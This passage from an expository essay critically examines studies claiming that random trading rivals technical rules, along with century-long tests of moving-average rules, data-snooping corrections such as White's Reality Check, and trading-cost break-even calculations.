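Biondo and colleagues also found that the coin's hit rate varied less from window to window than any rule's did. They concluded that a random trader runs less risk and is less likely to be "thrown out of the game" by a big loss.

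However, the Catania researchers averaged ten runs in each window. Averaging partly cancels the good and bad luck in ten independent sequences of coin tosses, but it doesn't change the result of a fixed rule, which makes the same predictions in every run. They had noted a year earlier, in *The beneficial role of random strategies in social and financial systems* (Biondo, Pluchino and Rapisarda, 2012), that the average is meaningful only for the random strategy because the others are deterministic.

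The size of the effect follows from the standard error of a hit rate. In a window of 192 days, one coin's hit rate has a standard deviation of √(0.25/192), or 3.6 points. The mean of ten coins has a standard deviation of 3.6/√10, or 1.1 points. If rises and falls are equally likely and unpredictable, each prediction of a fixed rule is also a fair bet, so its hit rate varies by 3.6 points, just like that of one coin. The same calculation applies to all four window lengths on the S&P 500:

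| Number of windows | Days in each | One coin, or one unskilled rule | Mean of ten coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,917 | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 9 | 639 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 18 | 319 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 30 | 192 | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |

The coin's average results should therefore vary about a third as much as each rule's results at every window length, even if none of the five strategies has any skill. With 30 windows, an unskilled rule would usually score between 43 and 57 percent, and the ten-coin mean between 48 and 52 percent.

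The chart that Biondo and colleagues cite to show that the coin's hit rate is stable plots ten-run averages for each of the 30 windows. They also give standard deviations averaged over ten runs, but don't specify whether they averaged the hit rates first. If they instead calculated a standard deviation for each run and then averaged those, the coin would gain no such advantage from averaging. It would then be hard to explain why its hit rate varied least on all four indexes, unless the rules' successes really came in clusters.

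Such clusters could occur in a market that sometimes trends and sometimes reverses. A momentum rule would then have long good and bad spells, and its hit rate would vary by more than 3.6 points. That would be a real difference in risk, but finding it requires comparing the rule with a single coin.

Even a calmer hit rate would not make the coin a safer investment. Suppose every strategy is either fully long or fully short each day. Its exposure e is then 1 or −1, so e² = 1 and

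(e × r)² = r².

The direction of the trader's bet changes the sign of the daily return but not its square, so all five strategies have practically the same daily volatility as buy-and-hold. The coin-toss trader takes the full risk of the index but on average earns none of its drift.

An investor could get the steadier returns of ten coins by dividing the money among ten coin-toss traders. On most days, though, some traders would be long while others were short, so their bets would largely offset one another. The net position, long or short, would average only a quarter of the money. Any strategy's returns would be steadier with the other three quarters held in cash.

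### Does a little randomness improve a rule?

The 2012 study tested only the coin toss, momentum and RSI, and only on the FTSE UK index. It was partly inspired by an experiment by the psychologist Richard Wiseman, in which a four-year-old picked British shares at random and made 5.8 percent in a year, while a professional trader lost 46.2 percent. Luck could explain the whole difference, because each had only one portfolio.

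All three strategies averaged just under 50 percent, with the coin slightly ahead. Biondo and colleagues acknowledged that this might depend on the index they had chosen. But in 2013, momentum had the highest average on the same index over the same 3,714 days. A fixed rule should get the same score on the same data, so unless the program changed, a different set of coin tosses probably changed the ranking. Even averaged over ten coins and the whole period, the coin-toss score has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, which could be enough to change the ranking when the averages are this close.

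They then replaced 20, 50 or 70 percent of the two rules' predictions with coin tosses. The average hit rates rose and the fluctuations shrank, so they concluded that some randomness significantly improves a strategy.

Both changes would occur without any benefit to a trader. A rule with hit rate h that makes a share P of its predictions by coin toss has an expected hit rate of

(1 − P)h + P/2.

Replacing some of a rule's predictions with coin tosses moves its hit rate toward 50 percent. If half the predictions are random, a 49 percent rule rises to 49.5 percent on average, and a 51 percent rule falls to 50.5 percent. The two rules that improved did so because they started below 50 percent. Reversing every prediction of a 49 percent rule would have helped more, raising its hit rate to 51 percent.

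The fluctuations shrink for the same reason as before. The ten runs share the rule's own predictions but have different coin tosses, so averaging reduces only the variation from the tosses. For an unskilled rule and a window of n days, the standard deviation of the ten-run average is

√{[(1 − P)²/4 + (P/2)(1 − P/2)/10] / n}.

In the study's shortest windows of 123 days, this gives 4.5 points for the rule alone, 3.7 with 20 percent coin tosses, 2.6 with 50 percent, 1.9 with 70 percent and 1.4 for coin tosses alone. A single trader's hit rate would vary by 4.5 points whatever the share of coin tosses.

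### Would random traders calm the market?

If investors imitate one another less, booms and panics might be smaller. The Catania group proposed random trading as a way to achieve this and built a model to test it. Biondo, Pluchino and Rapisarda (2014), in *Micro and Macro Benefits of Random Investments in Financial Markets*, link 1,600 simulated traders in a network, with four neighbors each on average. Every trader has some amount of information between 0 and 1. The simulation then repeats these steps:

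1. Public news raises everyone's information by random amounts until at least one trader reaches 1.
2. That trader bets on whether the Italian or American index will rise or fall, using the RSI rule.
3. The trader's own information drops to zero, and 84 percent of it passes to the neighbors in equal shares.
4. Any neighbor who now exceeds 1 copies the bet and passes information on in the same way, until nobody else exceeds 1.

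When everyone followed the RSI rule, the largest of these avalanches involved about 25 percent of the network. When 10 percent of the traders were random, the largest involved less than 3 percent. In a second network, where a few traders had very many neighbors, putting about eight random traders in those central positions cut the largest avalanche to less than 40 percent of its original size. Eight random traders in ordinary positions had no such effect. Biondo and colleagues suggest that a few important investment banks could invest at random under a central bank's supervision, so that other traders would stop reading signals into their trades.

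The random traders reduce avalanches because they are programmed not to react to their neighbors or pass on information. Biondo and colleagues justify this by arguing that a random trader has nothing to tell anyone, which is plausible. But index-fund investors who ignored their neighbors would block avalanches just as well in this model, so the result supports independence from the crowd rather than coin tossing.

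The model also has no market price for the traders to stabilize, because they bet on historical index moves, which their bets cannot change. Biondo and colleagues call an avalanche a "bubble" if its shared prediction was right and a "crash" if it was wrong, so a crowd that predicts a fall on a day when the index rises is a "crash." Smaller avalanches are therefore not direct evidence of smaller price swings. Some of the group's later models include an order book, a list of traders' offers to buy and sell. The one in *Order Book, Financial Markets and Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) also includes random traders, who buy, sell or hold with equal probability.

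The 2014 study also tracked traders' capital, under unusual betting rules. Each trader began with 1,000 credits, and the first bet did not count. After a win, traders staked half their capital on the next bet, and after a loss a tenth. On the Italian index, random traders ended with 950 credits on average, compared with 818 for all traders. On the S&P 500, the averages were 930 and 672. Biondo and colleagues call random trading more profitable and less risky, although 59 percent of random traders lost money on the Italian index and 78 percent on the S&P 500.

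The range of outcomes was much narrower for random traders. On the Italian index, they ended with between 360 and 2,250 credits, while the full population ranged from 9 to 57,665. Winning a bet of half one's capital multiplies it by 1.5, so the random traders' maximum of 2,250 is the result of two wins (1,000 × 1.5²), and the overall maximum of 57,665 is the result of ten (1,000 × 1.5¹⁰). On the S&P 500, the maximums correspond to three wins and twelve.

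Random traders apparently placed far fewer bets, as the model's rules would lead one to expect, because only public news could prompt them to bet, while the other traders could also be prompted by their neighbors. Betting less often narrows the range of outcomes with any strategy. Frequent betting at these stakes also ruins most people even at fair odds, since winning and then losing a bet of half one's capital leaves 75 percent of it (1.5 × 0.5). A fair comparison would give both groups the same number of bets.

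### Replies and later work

Little published work seems to examine the Catania claims directly. IDEAS, an online index of economics research, lists 26 works that cite *Are random trading strategies more successful than technical ones?*, and none is titled as a comment, reply or replication. Biondo, Pluchino or Rapisarda wrote or co-wrote eleven of the 26. IDEAS is incomplete, but there is no sign that anyone has published a rerun of the experiment with a single coin.

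The group's later work studies portfolios rather than hit rates. *Portfolio Optimization and Trading Strategies* (Biondo, Mazzarino and Rossello) simulates investors who forecast with twelve algorithms from technical analysis and choose portfolios with the highest expected Sharpe ratio. *Trading strategies and Financial Performances* (Biondo, Mazzarino and Pluchino, 2024) compares three approaches on real prices and in a simulated order book: maximizing the Sharpe ratio, minimizing the expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases), and trading at random.

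Their conclusion is more cautious than the 2013 one. They find that the superiority of technical and analytical methods over a random strategy "is not obvious," and that some investors may prefer a lower but safer profit to a higher, riskier one. By measuring portfolio performance and volatility, Biondo and colleagues at least address what Castaldo found missing. Failing to show that a method is superior is a weaker result than showing that random trading is as good.

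### Random timing on the Shenzhen exchange

*Strategies used as spectroscopy of financial markets reveal new stylized facts* (Zhou, Mu and colleagues, 2011) gives random trading a more serious test, because it measures the profits of real investors in China after costs. It analyzes orders for 43 stocks on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange throughout 2003: 32 A-shares, which only domestic investors could trade, and 11 B-shares, which foreigners could also buy. The data cover about 2.3 million investors in A-shares and 135,000 in B-shares.

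Zhou and colleagues simulated each investor's trading 2,000 times, keeping the stocks, the number of trades and the size of each trade but moving the trades to random times. They included commissions and fees of up to 0.3 percent on each trade, with a minimum charge, and a tax of 0.1 percent on sales. The comparison therefore measured the effect of the investors' timing, separate from their choice of stocks.

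Randomly timed trades had a higher average return than the real trades of investors who traded equally often. This held for both individuals and institutions, and in both types of shares. Individual investors in A-shares lost money on average, while the corresponding random trades made a profit. Trading costs alone cannot explain the difference, because the random trades' returns also included them.

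Zhou and colleagues also compared real and random traders separately among winners and losers. Random winners earned more than real winners in all four groups. Among losers, random timing did slightly worse in A-shares and about the same in B-shares. This comparison can mislead because it sorts each set of traders by final result, so the random winners are not the random versions of the real winners. If random timing spreads results more widely, its winners will gain more and its losers will lose more, even if the overall average stays the same.

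The random strategy also did not match the real investors' time in the market. Two moments chosen at random within a year are four months apart on average. If someone bought a stock and sold it a week later, the typical random version would hold it for about four months. In a market that rises 12 percent over the year, four months bring about 4 percent and a week only 0.2 percent, so the random version would look far better without any timing skill. For investors who held a stock nearly all year, random times would usually shorten the holding period and make the random version look worse.

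This mismatch matters more because of how Zhou and colleagues measured returns. They divided an investor's total profit by the total cost of all purchases, so an investor who used the same 1,000 yuan for ten successive purchases counted as having invested 10,000. The result is close to an average return per purchase, which depends on how long each holding lasts. When they compared real and random trades with equal average holding times, random timing still did better in B-shares and for long holding periods. This comparison is better evidence of poor timing than the overall averages, although it covers fewer cases.

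The random traders in Zhou and colleagues' study buy and sell at prices that real investors produced while trying to make money. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the results would probably be quite different if most people traded at random, and that some individuals may beat random timing. The study covers a huge number of investors, but they were all trading the same 43 stocks in 2003, so the sample's size does little to rule out that the results reflect peculiarities of that year.

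## Do technical rules beat chance over a century of index prices?

Simple technical rules beat chance by a wide margin on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986, but the evidence that they have done so since is poor. The coin-toss experiments could not have found this, because they covered at most 23 years and scored only the direction of each daily move. The Dow tracks large American companies, 12 at first and 30 today, and its daily closes go back to the 19th century. Researchers have tried thousands of rules on those prices, and anyone who tries enough rules will find one that worked by luck.

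### Twenty-six rules on ninety years of prices

Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron (1992), in *Simple Technical Trading Rules and the Stochastic Properties of Stock Returns*, tested two popular kinds of rule. A moving-average rule signals "buy" when the latest price, or its average over a few days, is above its average over the last 50, 150 or 200 days, and "sell" when it is below. Some versions follow the signal day by day, while others hold a position for ten days after each crossing. A range-break rule buys when the price rises above its highest close of the last 50, 150 or 200 days and sells when it falls below its lowest. Half of the 26 rules also had a 1 percent band, so they ignored smaller crossings.

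The Dow rose 0.017 percent on an average day. For the moving-average rules that follow the signal daily, Brock and colleagues found an average rise of 0.042 percent on buy days and an average fall of 0.025 percent on sell days. These figures are consistent with the overall average if the rules signaled "buy" on about 63 percent of days. A trader who was long on those days and short on the others would have made about 0.036 percent a day, or 9 percent a year. By the exposure identity, the trader's average exposure of 0.25 accounts for only 0.004 of the 0.036, and timing accounts for the rest.

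### Building artificial histories

On a random walk, buy days and sell days have the same expected return. Simple departures from a random walk might still produce a gap between them, so Brock and colleagues fitted four models to the Dow's returns:

| Model | What it assumes about daily returns |
|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | A constant average plus an unpredictable step |
| AR(1) | The expected return depends partly on yesterday's return: rₜ = a + ρrₜ₋₁ + eₜ |
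| GARCH-M | Large surprises make the following days more volatile, and the expected return varies with expected volatility |
| Exponential GARCH | Volatility persists, and falls may raise it more than equally large rises |

The procedure is a bootstrap, meaning that it draws many artificial samples from the data:

1. Fit the model to the real returns.
2. Subtract the return the model predicts for each day from the real one. What remains is the residual, the part that the model cannot explain. In the GARCH models, also divide it by that day's predicted volatility.
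3. Draw residuals at random, allowing repeats, and feed them through the fitted equations to build artificial returns and prices.
4. Apply the trading rules to the artificial prices and record the gap between buy-day and sell-day returns.
5. Repeat many times and count how often the artificial gap is at least as large as the real one.

With the random-walk model, this is almost the same as shuffling the returns. Shuffling destroys the link between one day's return and the next, which the AR(1) model preserves, and the calm and turbulent spells, which the GARCH models preserve. Brock and colleagues found that the rules' returns on the actual Dow were inconsistent with all four models. The Dow therefore had some pattern that the models lack, unless the 26 rules succeeded because of how they were chosen.

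### Data snooping

Data snooping means using the same data to pick a rule and to judge it. If a researcher tests 26 independent, unskilled rules at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74 percent.

Snooping also inflates returns, especially in short records. A rule that is always long or short is about as volatile as the index itself, say 17 percent a year. Over ten years, its average annual return has a standard error of 17/√10, or 5.4 percentage points. The best of 26 independent rules with no predictive power would, on average, return about two standard errors above zero, or 11 percent a year. The best of 7,846 would return 3.8 standard errors above zero, or about 20 percent. Over a century, the corresponding returns would be only 3.4 and 6.5 percent a year.

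Data snooping can still bias the results of a careful researcher who tests only a few rules, because investors have already tried thousands and the ones that reach textbooks are those that worked. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, argue that a test must therefore cover all the rules from which today's popular ones might have come. They repeat the story of a fund manager who searched a United Nations data disk and found that butter production in Bangladesh was the best predictor of the S&P 500.

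The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the best rule's p-value by the number of rules. It is too strict when many of the rules are nearly the same, such as 150-day and 200-day moving averages, because they don't provide separate chances of a lucky result. It can also be useless. With 500 simulations, the smallest p-value a researcher can distinguish from zero is about 0.002, and multiplying that by 7,846 rules gives nearly 16.

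### White's Reality Check

The econometrician Halbert White devised a test, the Reality Check, that allows for the resemblance between rules. It compares the best rule's record with what the luckiest rule would achieve if none had any advantage. Sullivan and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. For every rule k and every day, subtract the benchmark's return from the rule's return. Average the differences over all n days to get f̄ₖ.
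2. Find the largest value of √n × f̄ₖ among all the rules, and call it V.
3. Build an artificial record out of blocks of real days. Start on a random day. After each day, continue to the next one with a probability of 90 percent, or else jump to a new random day. The blocks then average ten days. Use the same days for every rule.
4. Calculate each rule's average difference in the artificial record, f̄ₖ*, and subtract its real average. Find the largest value of √n × (f̄ₖ* − f̄ₖ) among all the rules, and call it V*.
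5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to get 500 values of V*. The adjusted p-value is the share of them that are at least as large as V.

The Reality Check resamples the returns the rules actually made, whereas the procedure of Brock and colleagues builds new prices and runs the rules again. Each resample uses the same days for every rule, so near copies do well or badly together and count as little more than one rule. Subtracting each rule's actual average return simulates the case where no rule has an advantage and the rules differ only by luck.

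Suppose rule A beat the benchmark by 0.04 points a day and rule B trailed it by 0.01. In one artificial record, A beats the benchmark by 0.05 and B beats it by 0.04. Subtracting each rule's real result from its artificial one leaves 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, which are the amounts due to luck. B's 0.05 exceeds A's real lead of 0.04, so this record counts as evidence that luck could have produced A's result.

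Very bad rules can distort this comparison. Suppose a volatile rule C trailed the benchmark by 0.30 points a day in the real record and trails by 0.22 in the artificial one. C never came close to beating the benchmark, but the Reality Check counts the 0.08 difference as luck, which makes A look less impressive. The economist Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability (SPA) makes two changes. It divides each rule's average by its standard error, so volatile rules do not dominate, and it stops bringing the worst rules up to zero. With ten years of daily data, the cutoff is about two standard errors below the benchmark. If C falls below it, C enters the comparison at −0.22 instead of 0.08 and cannot be the luckiest rule. *Technical trading revisited* (Bajgrowicz and Scaillet, 2012) describes the SPA test as more powerful for this reason, meaning it is more likely to detect a rule that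 really is good.

### The best of 7,846 rules

Sullivan and colleagues expanded the 26 rules to 7,846. The larger set has 2,049 moving-average rules, 497 filter rules, 1,220 rules based on recent highs and lows, and 2,040 that trade when the price leaves a narrow channel. Another 2,040 use on-balance volume, a running total that adds the day's trading volume after a rise and subtracts it after a fall. The table shows annual returns before costs, excluding dividends.

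| Prices | Best of 26 rules | Adjusted p | Best of 7,846 rules | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1914 | 9.5% | 0.021 | 16.5% | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1915–1938 | 13.9% | below 0.002 | 20.1% | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1939–1962 | 9.5% | below 0.002 | 25.5% | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1962–1986 | 7.9% | 0.004 | 23.8% | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1897–1996 | 9.4% | below 0.002 | 17.2% | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 8.6% | 0.154 | 14.4% | 0.341 |
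| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 4.3% | 0.421 | 9.4% | 0.908 |

Over the century, the most profitable rule was to be long when the Dow closed above its five-day average and short when it closed below. It made 17.2 percent a year, against 4.3 percent for buy-and-hold. Sullivan and colleagues report that fewer than 40 percent of its 6,310 trades made money, so judging the rule by its share of winning trades would have been misleading. The average long trade gained 0.39 percent and the average short trade 0.19 percent.

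The winning rules from 1939 to 1986 were even simpler. They compared on-balance volume with its two-day average. The latest value is above that average exactly when it is above the previous day's value, and on-balance volume rises whenever the price rises. The rules therefore amount to being long after a rise and short after a fall, the opposite of the bet against yesterday's move in the coin-toss experiments.

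Such a rule needs only a faint pattern. If daily returns have a bell-shaped distribution with an average of zero, a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between one day and the next, it earns on average

ρσ√(2/π)

a day. With a correlation of 0.1 and daily moves of 0.9 percent, this is 0.07 percent a day, or 18 percent a year before costs. The correlation explains only 1 percent of the variance of returns, and the rule is right on about 53 percent of days.

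The results for 1987 to 1996 are much weaker and offer no significant evidence for the rules. Sullivan and colleagues say in their introduction that the probability that the best rule did not outperform is "nearly 12 percent," but their detailed results give p-values of 0.154 for the 26 rules and 0.341 for all 7,846. A p-value is also not the probability that a rule has no skill.

The effect of data snooping is clearest in S&P 500 futures. The best rule made 9.4 percent a year. Its p-value would have been 0.04 if it had been the only rule tested, but it was 0.91 after adjusting for the other 7,845. When rules were judged by Sharpe ratio, the best one had a p-value below 0.002 on its own and 0.99 after the adjustment.

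### What it means to beat cash

Sullivan and colleagues used staying out of the market, which returns zero, as their formal benchmark. Buy-and-hold, which takes no timing skill, would have beaten it by 4.3 percentage points a year over the century.

Using such an easy benchmark makes little difference for the five-day rule. Its long trades lasted 4.7 days on average and its short trades 3.9, so its average exposure was only about 0.09. With a drift of 4.3 percent, that exposure accounts for 0.4 of the 17.2 points. Dividends would narrow the rule's lead over buy-and-hold, because a trader who is short almost half the time receives almost none on balance. If dividends averaged 4 percent a year, the lead would shrink from about 13 points to 9.

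The best rule of 1987 to 1996 was different. It bought after a 12 percent rise and made six trades in ten years. Its four long positions lasted 598 trading days on average and its two short positions 39, for an average exposure of about 0.94. The Dow rose from 1,896 to 6,448 in those years, roughly 12 percent a year with continuous compounding, so exposure accounts for about 11 of the rule's 14.4 points. Beating cash should have been easy in such a market, so the rules' failure to do so convincingly counts more heavily against them.

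Brock and colleagues also suggested a different reading of the benchmark, which Sullivan and colleagues repeat. Start with a permanent holding of the index, double it on a buy signal with borrowed money, and sell it on a sell signal. If S is the rule's original exposure and y is the index return, the new strategy beats buy-and-hold by

(1 + S)y − y = Sy,

the same amount by which the original strategy beats cash. Buy-and-hold is now the benchmark in name, but the problem of exposure remains. A rule that always signals "buy" would hold twice the index forever and would appear to beat buy-and-hold by the full drift.

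Bajgrowicz and Scaillet mention a better benchmark, from work by Mark Ready. It averages stock and bond returns, weighted by the share of days the trading rule spends in each, so the rule cannot be expected to beat it merely through its exposure to stocks.

### Could an investor have picked the winners?

A trader in 1897 could not have known that the five-day rule would perform best over the next century. Sullivan and colleagues therefore simulated a trader who each day follows whichever rule has made the most money so far. This strategy, which uses only past prices, made 14.9 percent a year before costs over the full century, but only 2.8 percent from 1987 to 1996. On S&P 500 futures, it lost 5.5 percent a year. The five-day rule, also the best performer up to the end of 1986, made the same 2.8 percent in the following decade, with a p-value of 0.32.

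Bajgrowicz and Scaillet gave the investor a portfolio of rules instead of one. The Reality Check is of little help in building such a portfolio, because it says only whether the best rule beats the benchmark. They used the false discovery rate, the expected share of lucky rules among those selected. To estimate it among rules that appear to make money, they calculated

½ × π₀ × l × γ / R.

Here l is the number of rules tested, γ is the p-value cutoff, R is the number of profitable rules with p-values at or below it, and π₀ is the share of rules with no real advantage or disadvantage. The factor of one half reflects that luck produces false losers as often as false winners. The p-values of rules with no real effect spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of truly good or bad rules bunch near 0, so the number of p-values well away from 0 gives an estimate of π₀.

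Suppose that 60 percent of the 7,846 rules have no effect and that 235 profitable rules have p-values of 0.01 or less. We would expect luck alone to produce ½ × 0.6 × 7,846 × 0.01, or about 24, of those 235, so the false discovery rate is 10 percent. Bajgrowicz and Scaillet targeted that rate when they built their portfolios.

Measured by Sharpe ratio before costs, a substantial share of rules had genuine predictive power until the early 1960s. From 1915 to 1938, the share was more than 20 percent, although the best single rule narrowly failed the Reality Check (p = 0.11). From 1962 to 2011, the estimated share was zero, even though the best rule easily passed the Reality Check for 1962 to 1986. Another method identified only 15 successful rules in that shorter period, or 0.2 percent of the total, too few to register in an estimate of the overall share.

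Bajgrowicz and Scaillet then chose a new portfolio every month, using only the previous month's prices, and recorded how it did in the month that followed. The table gives annualized Sharpe ratios before costs:

| Period | Month used to choose the rules | Following month | Buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1897–1914 | 3.41 | 0.47 | −0.12 |
| 1915–1938 | 4.62 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1939–1962 | 4.77 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
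| 1962–1986 | 5.34 | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| 1987–1996 | 4.52 | −0.34 | 0.66 |
| 1997–2011 | 4.55 | −0.74 | 0.12 |

On average, fewer than 5 percent of the rules stayed in the portfolio from one month to the next. Bajgrowicz and Scaillet conclude that an investor could never have picked the best-performing rules in advance.

That conclusion is too strong for the early decades. A month is too short a record for choosing rules, since one standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio over a month is about 3.5. That makes it almost impossible to tell a rule with an excellent true ratio of 1 from a useless one. Bajgrowicz and Scaillet got similar results when they updated the portfolio every six months, but the standard error over six months is still about 1.4. Follow-the-leader used the whole past record and did very well before 1987, at least when costs are ignored. Bajgrowicz and Scaillet overlook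 this strategy when they complain that Sullivan and colleagues always measured performance in hindsight.

### Younger markets and newer data

Po-Hsuan Hsu and Chung-Ming Kuan searched even more widely, testing 39,832 rules and strategies on four American indexes with data from 1989 to 2002. They included 18,326 simple rules, the opposite of each, and 3,180 strategies that combine rules or switch between them. According to LeCompte's summary in *Technical Trading Thoroughly Tested*, the best simple rules were highly significant on the NASDAQ Composite and the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, but not on the Dow or S&P 500. Hsu and Kuan suggested that the markets' maturity explained the difference.

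The best simple rule on both the NASDAQ and the Russell was a two-day moving average, which again means going long after a rise and short after a fall. None of the opposite rules was significantly profitable. The success may not have lasted. Wes Williams, a former hedge fund manager who programmed the approach for the Russell 2000 from 2003 onward, told LeCompte that the results were "quite disappointing."

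Jiali Fang, Ben Jacobsen and Yafeng Qin applied the 26 rules from Brock and colleagues' 1992 study, unchanged, to later prices. This avoids data snooping without any statistical adjustment, because later prices cannot have influenced the choice of rules. According to LeCompte, in *True Out-of-Sample Test of “Best” Technical Trading Rules*, they found little or no support for the rules on the Dow or the S&P 500 from 1987 to March 2011. During this period, the Dow rose, on average, after most of the sell signals. A dollar invested using a 50-day moving-average rule shrank to 85 cents before trading costs, while a dollar in buy-and-hold grew to $3.87. The published Dow rose about 6.5-fold over those years, so the $3.87 must come from some other calculation, but a higher buy-and-hold figure would widen the gap.

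Some of that gap comes from being short in a rising market. The change in returns after sell signals is more informative, because before 1987 the market had fallen on average after them.

International evidence is more favorable to the rules. Rink (2023), in *The predictive ability of technical trading rules*, tested 6,406 rules on the main indexes of 23 developed and 18 emerging markets, some over as many as 66 years. After adjusting for snooping, Rink found rules that significantly beat buy-and-hold, a harder benchmark than cash, in most of the markets. The comparison is still in hindsight, however. The adjustment accounts for rules that did well by luck but not for rules that stopped working, so a rule that did very well until 1985 can pass because of its early returns.

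A recent test on Chinese indexes does not fit the idea that rules work better in younger markets. *Profitability of Technical Trading Rules in the Chinese Stock Market* (2025) applies 38,456 rules to the Shanghai Composite and to an index of the Growth Enterprise Market, a board for newer companies that opened in 2009. After the adjustment for data snooping, a few complex rules beat the Shanghai index in some periods, but none beat the younger index. This evidence comes from only one country, but youth alone evidently doesn't make an index predictable.

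Brock and colleagues' 1992 results survived correction for the number of rules tried in all four periods they studied, when Sullivan and colleagues judged the rules by average return. The results did not hold on later prices, as *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of ICT's Accumulation-Manipulation-Distribution (AMD) Model* (2026) correctly notes. *Retail Trader's Ruin* (2026) wrongly states that they failed the correction, which would suggest luck in the original sample rather than a later change in the market.

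### Luck, risk, stale prices or competition?

Bajgrowicz and Scaillet call the early success of technical rules a statistical anomaly that researchers found through extensive data snooping. But luck is a very implausible explanation for the fastest rules. The five-day rule returned 18.7 percent a year from 1897 to 1986. With annual volatility of 17 percent, the standard error over ninety years is 1.8 points, so the return was about ten standard errors above zero. The best of a billion independent rules with no predictive power would, on average, be only about six standard errors above zero.

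Luck is a more plausible explanation for the slower rules, the best of which made 10 percent a year. Fang and colleagues suspect luck because the profits vanished abruptly after 1986 instead of fading, and because the rules also failed on Dow Jones prices from 1885 to 1896, before the original sample began. If traders had gradually competed away a real pattern, it should have been strongest in the 1880s. But over twelve years, the standard error of a rule's annual return is 4.9 percentage points, so even a rule with a true return of 9 percent would miss statistical significance about half the time. The abrupt end is not decisive either, because S&P 500 futures, introduced in 1982, could have changed the market quickly.

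The rules' profits do not appear to have been a reward for holding the index when it was riskier. Brock and colleagues found that returns were higher and less volatile after buy signals than after sell signals. The negative returns after sell signals are even harder to explain, because investors should not hold a risky index that they expect to fall. Fama's argument for buy-and-hold rests on that premise, which the sell days appear to violate. Risk would also have had to change very quickly to account for the profits of the five-day rule, whose trades lasted about four days.

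Stale prices could be another explanation for the fast rules' results. An index uses the last traded price of every share, and some shares may not have traded for hours. If good news arrives late in the day, frequently traded shares rise at once and rarely traded ones catch up the next morning. The index then appears to rise two days running, though nobody could have bought the rarely traded shares at their old prices. This would make buying after a rise look profitable, and the effect would be stronger among the small companies of the Russell 2000 than among the large companies of the Dow.

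When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by a day, the best rule's return fell from 17.2 to 7.8 percent, but its adjusted p-value was still below 0.002. Stale prices therefore cannot explain all of the return. They may not even explain the whole drop, because a real pattern that lasted only a day would also disappear with the delay. Futures prices come from actual trades in the contract and are much less prone to staleness, but the futures record begins in 1984, too late to test whether the earlier profits were real.

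Competition may have removed whatever real predictive power the rules had. Sullivan and colleagues note that trading became cheaper and easier over the century, which would have helped traders exploit short-lived patterns until they disappeared. Bajgrowicz and Scaillet add that institutions owned less than 10 percent of American shares in 1950 and more than half by 1994, although they doubt that institutions are necessarily more sophisticated. They also cite a later study by Hsu, Kuan and a third author, which found that rules could predict indexes of growth companies and emerging markets, at least until exchange-traded funds on those indexes appeared. Such a fund lets investors trade the whole index as easily as a single share. The timing favors competition over stale prices as the explanation, because launching a fund doesn't by itself make the prices of rarely traded shares more current.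 However, traders who keep a fund's price in line with its shares may also cause those shares to trade more often.

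## How much do trading costs change the result?

The five-day rule returned 17.2 percent a year on the Dow before trading costs. A trader following it would have switched between long and short 63 times a year for a century and paid for every switch. A rule that predicts prices can therefore still lose money after costs.

### What a trade costs

A trader pays the broker a commission. Dealers also sell at a slightly higher price than they buy, and each trade costs the trader about half of this gap, called the bid-ask spread. A large order moves the price against the trader before it is completely filled, an effect called price impact. Short sellers pay a fee to whoever lends them the shares. Some governments also tax trades, and Zhou and colleagues included a 0.1 percent tax on sales in their simulations of the Shenzhen exchange.

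The one-way cost is the cost of a single purchase or sale, as a percentage of the amount traded. A round trip is a purchase and a sale together. Bajgrowicz and Scaillet collected estimates from earlier research and asked brokers, banks and hedge funds what they charged or paid around 2011:

| Cost | Period | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Commission and half the spread, largest New York shares | 1960–1975 | 1.35% one-way |
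| All costs of buying exchange-listed American shares | 1991–1993 | 0.49% one-way |
| All costs of trading index futures | about 2011 | 0.013% one-way |
| Fee for borrowing shares | 1926–1933 | 0.35% a month |
| Fee for borrowing shares | 2000–2001 | 0.41% a year |

The futures figure comes from their estimate of 0.26 percent a year for an account that trades 20 times its value. They estimated that a trader could trade about $3 billion of S&P 500 futures a day, or $100 million of Dow futures, without moving the price. Exchange-traded funds cost more to trade. Futures are also easy to short because the trader does not have to borrow shares.

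### Break-even cost

The break-even cost is the cost per trade at which a strategy's advantage falls to zero. Sullivan and colleagues calculated it for the five-day rule by dividing the annual return by the number of trades a year:

17.17 / 63.1 = 0.27 percent per trade.

A "trade" here is a whole position, held for 4.3 days on average. The rule is always long or short, so each change of position involves trading twice the capital. For example, someone with $1,000 in the index must sell $2,000 worth to end up $1,000 short. The one-way break-even cost is therefore half of 0.27 percent, or about 0.14 percent, and this is the number to compare with the one-way costs in the table.

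For any strategy, the amount traded in a year, as a multiple of capital, is

K = 252 × average of |eₜ − eₜ₋₁|,

where eₜ is the exposure on day t and 252 is the number of trading days in a year. If A is the annual advantage before costs, the one-way break-even cost is A / K. For the five-day rule, K is about 126.

The break-even cost also depends on the benchmark. Sullivan and colleagues measured the rule's advantage over cash. Its lead over buy-and-hold was about 13 percentage points, which gives a one-way break-even cost of 0.10 percent. Adding dividends of 4 percent a year to the buy-and-hold return would lower that to 0.07 percent.

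Sullivan and colleagues thought that actual costs were probably above 0.27 percent per trade at the start of the twentieth century and below it by the end. But the rule's return had also fallen by then, to 2.8 percent a year from 1987 to 1996. If the rule traded as often as before, its one-way break-even cost was only about 0.02 percent.

### Trading a day late

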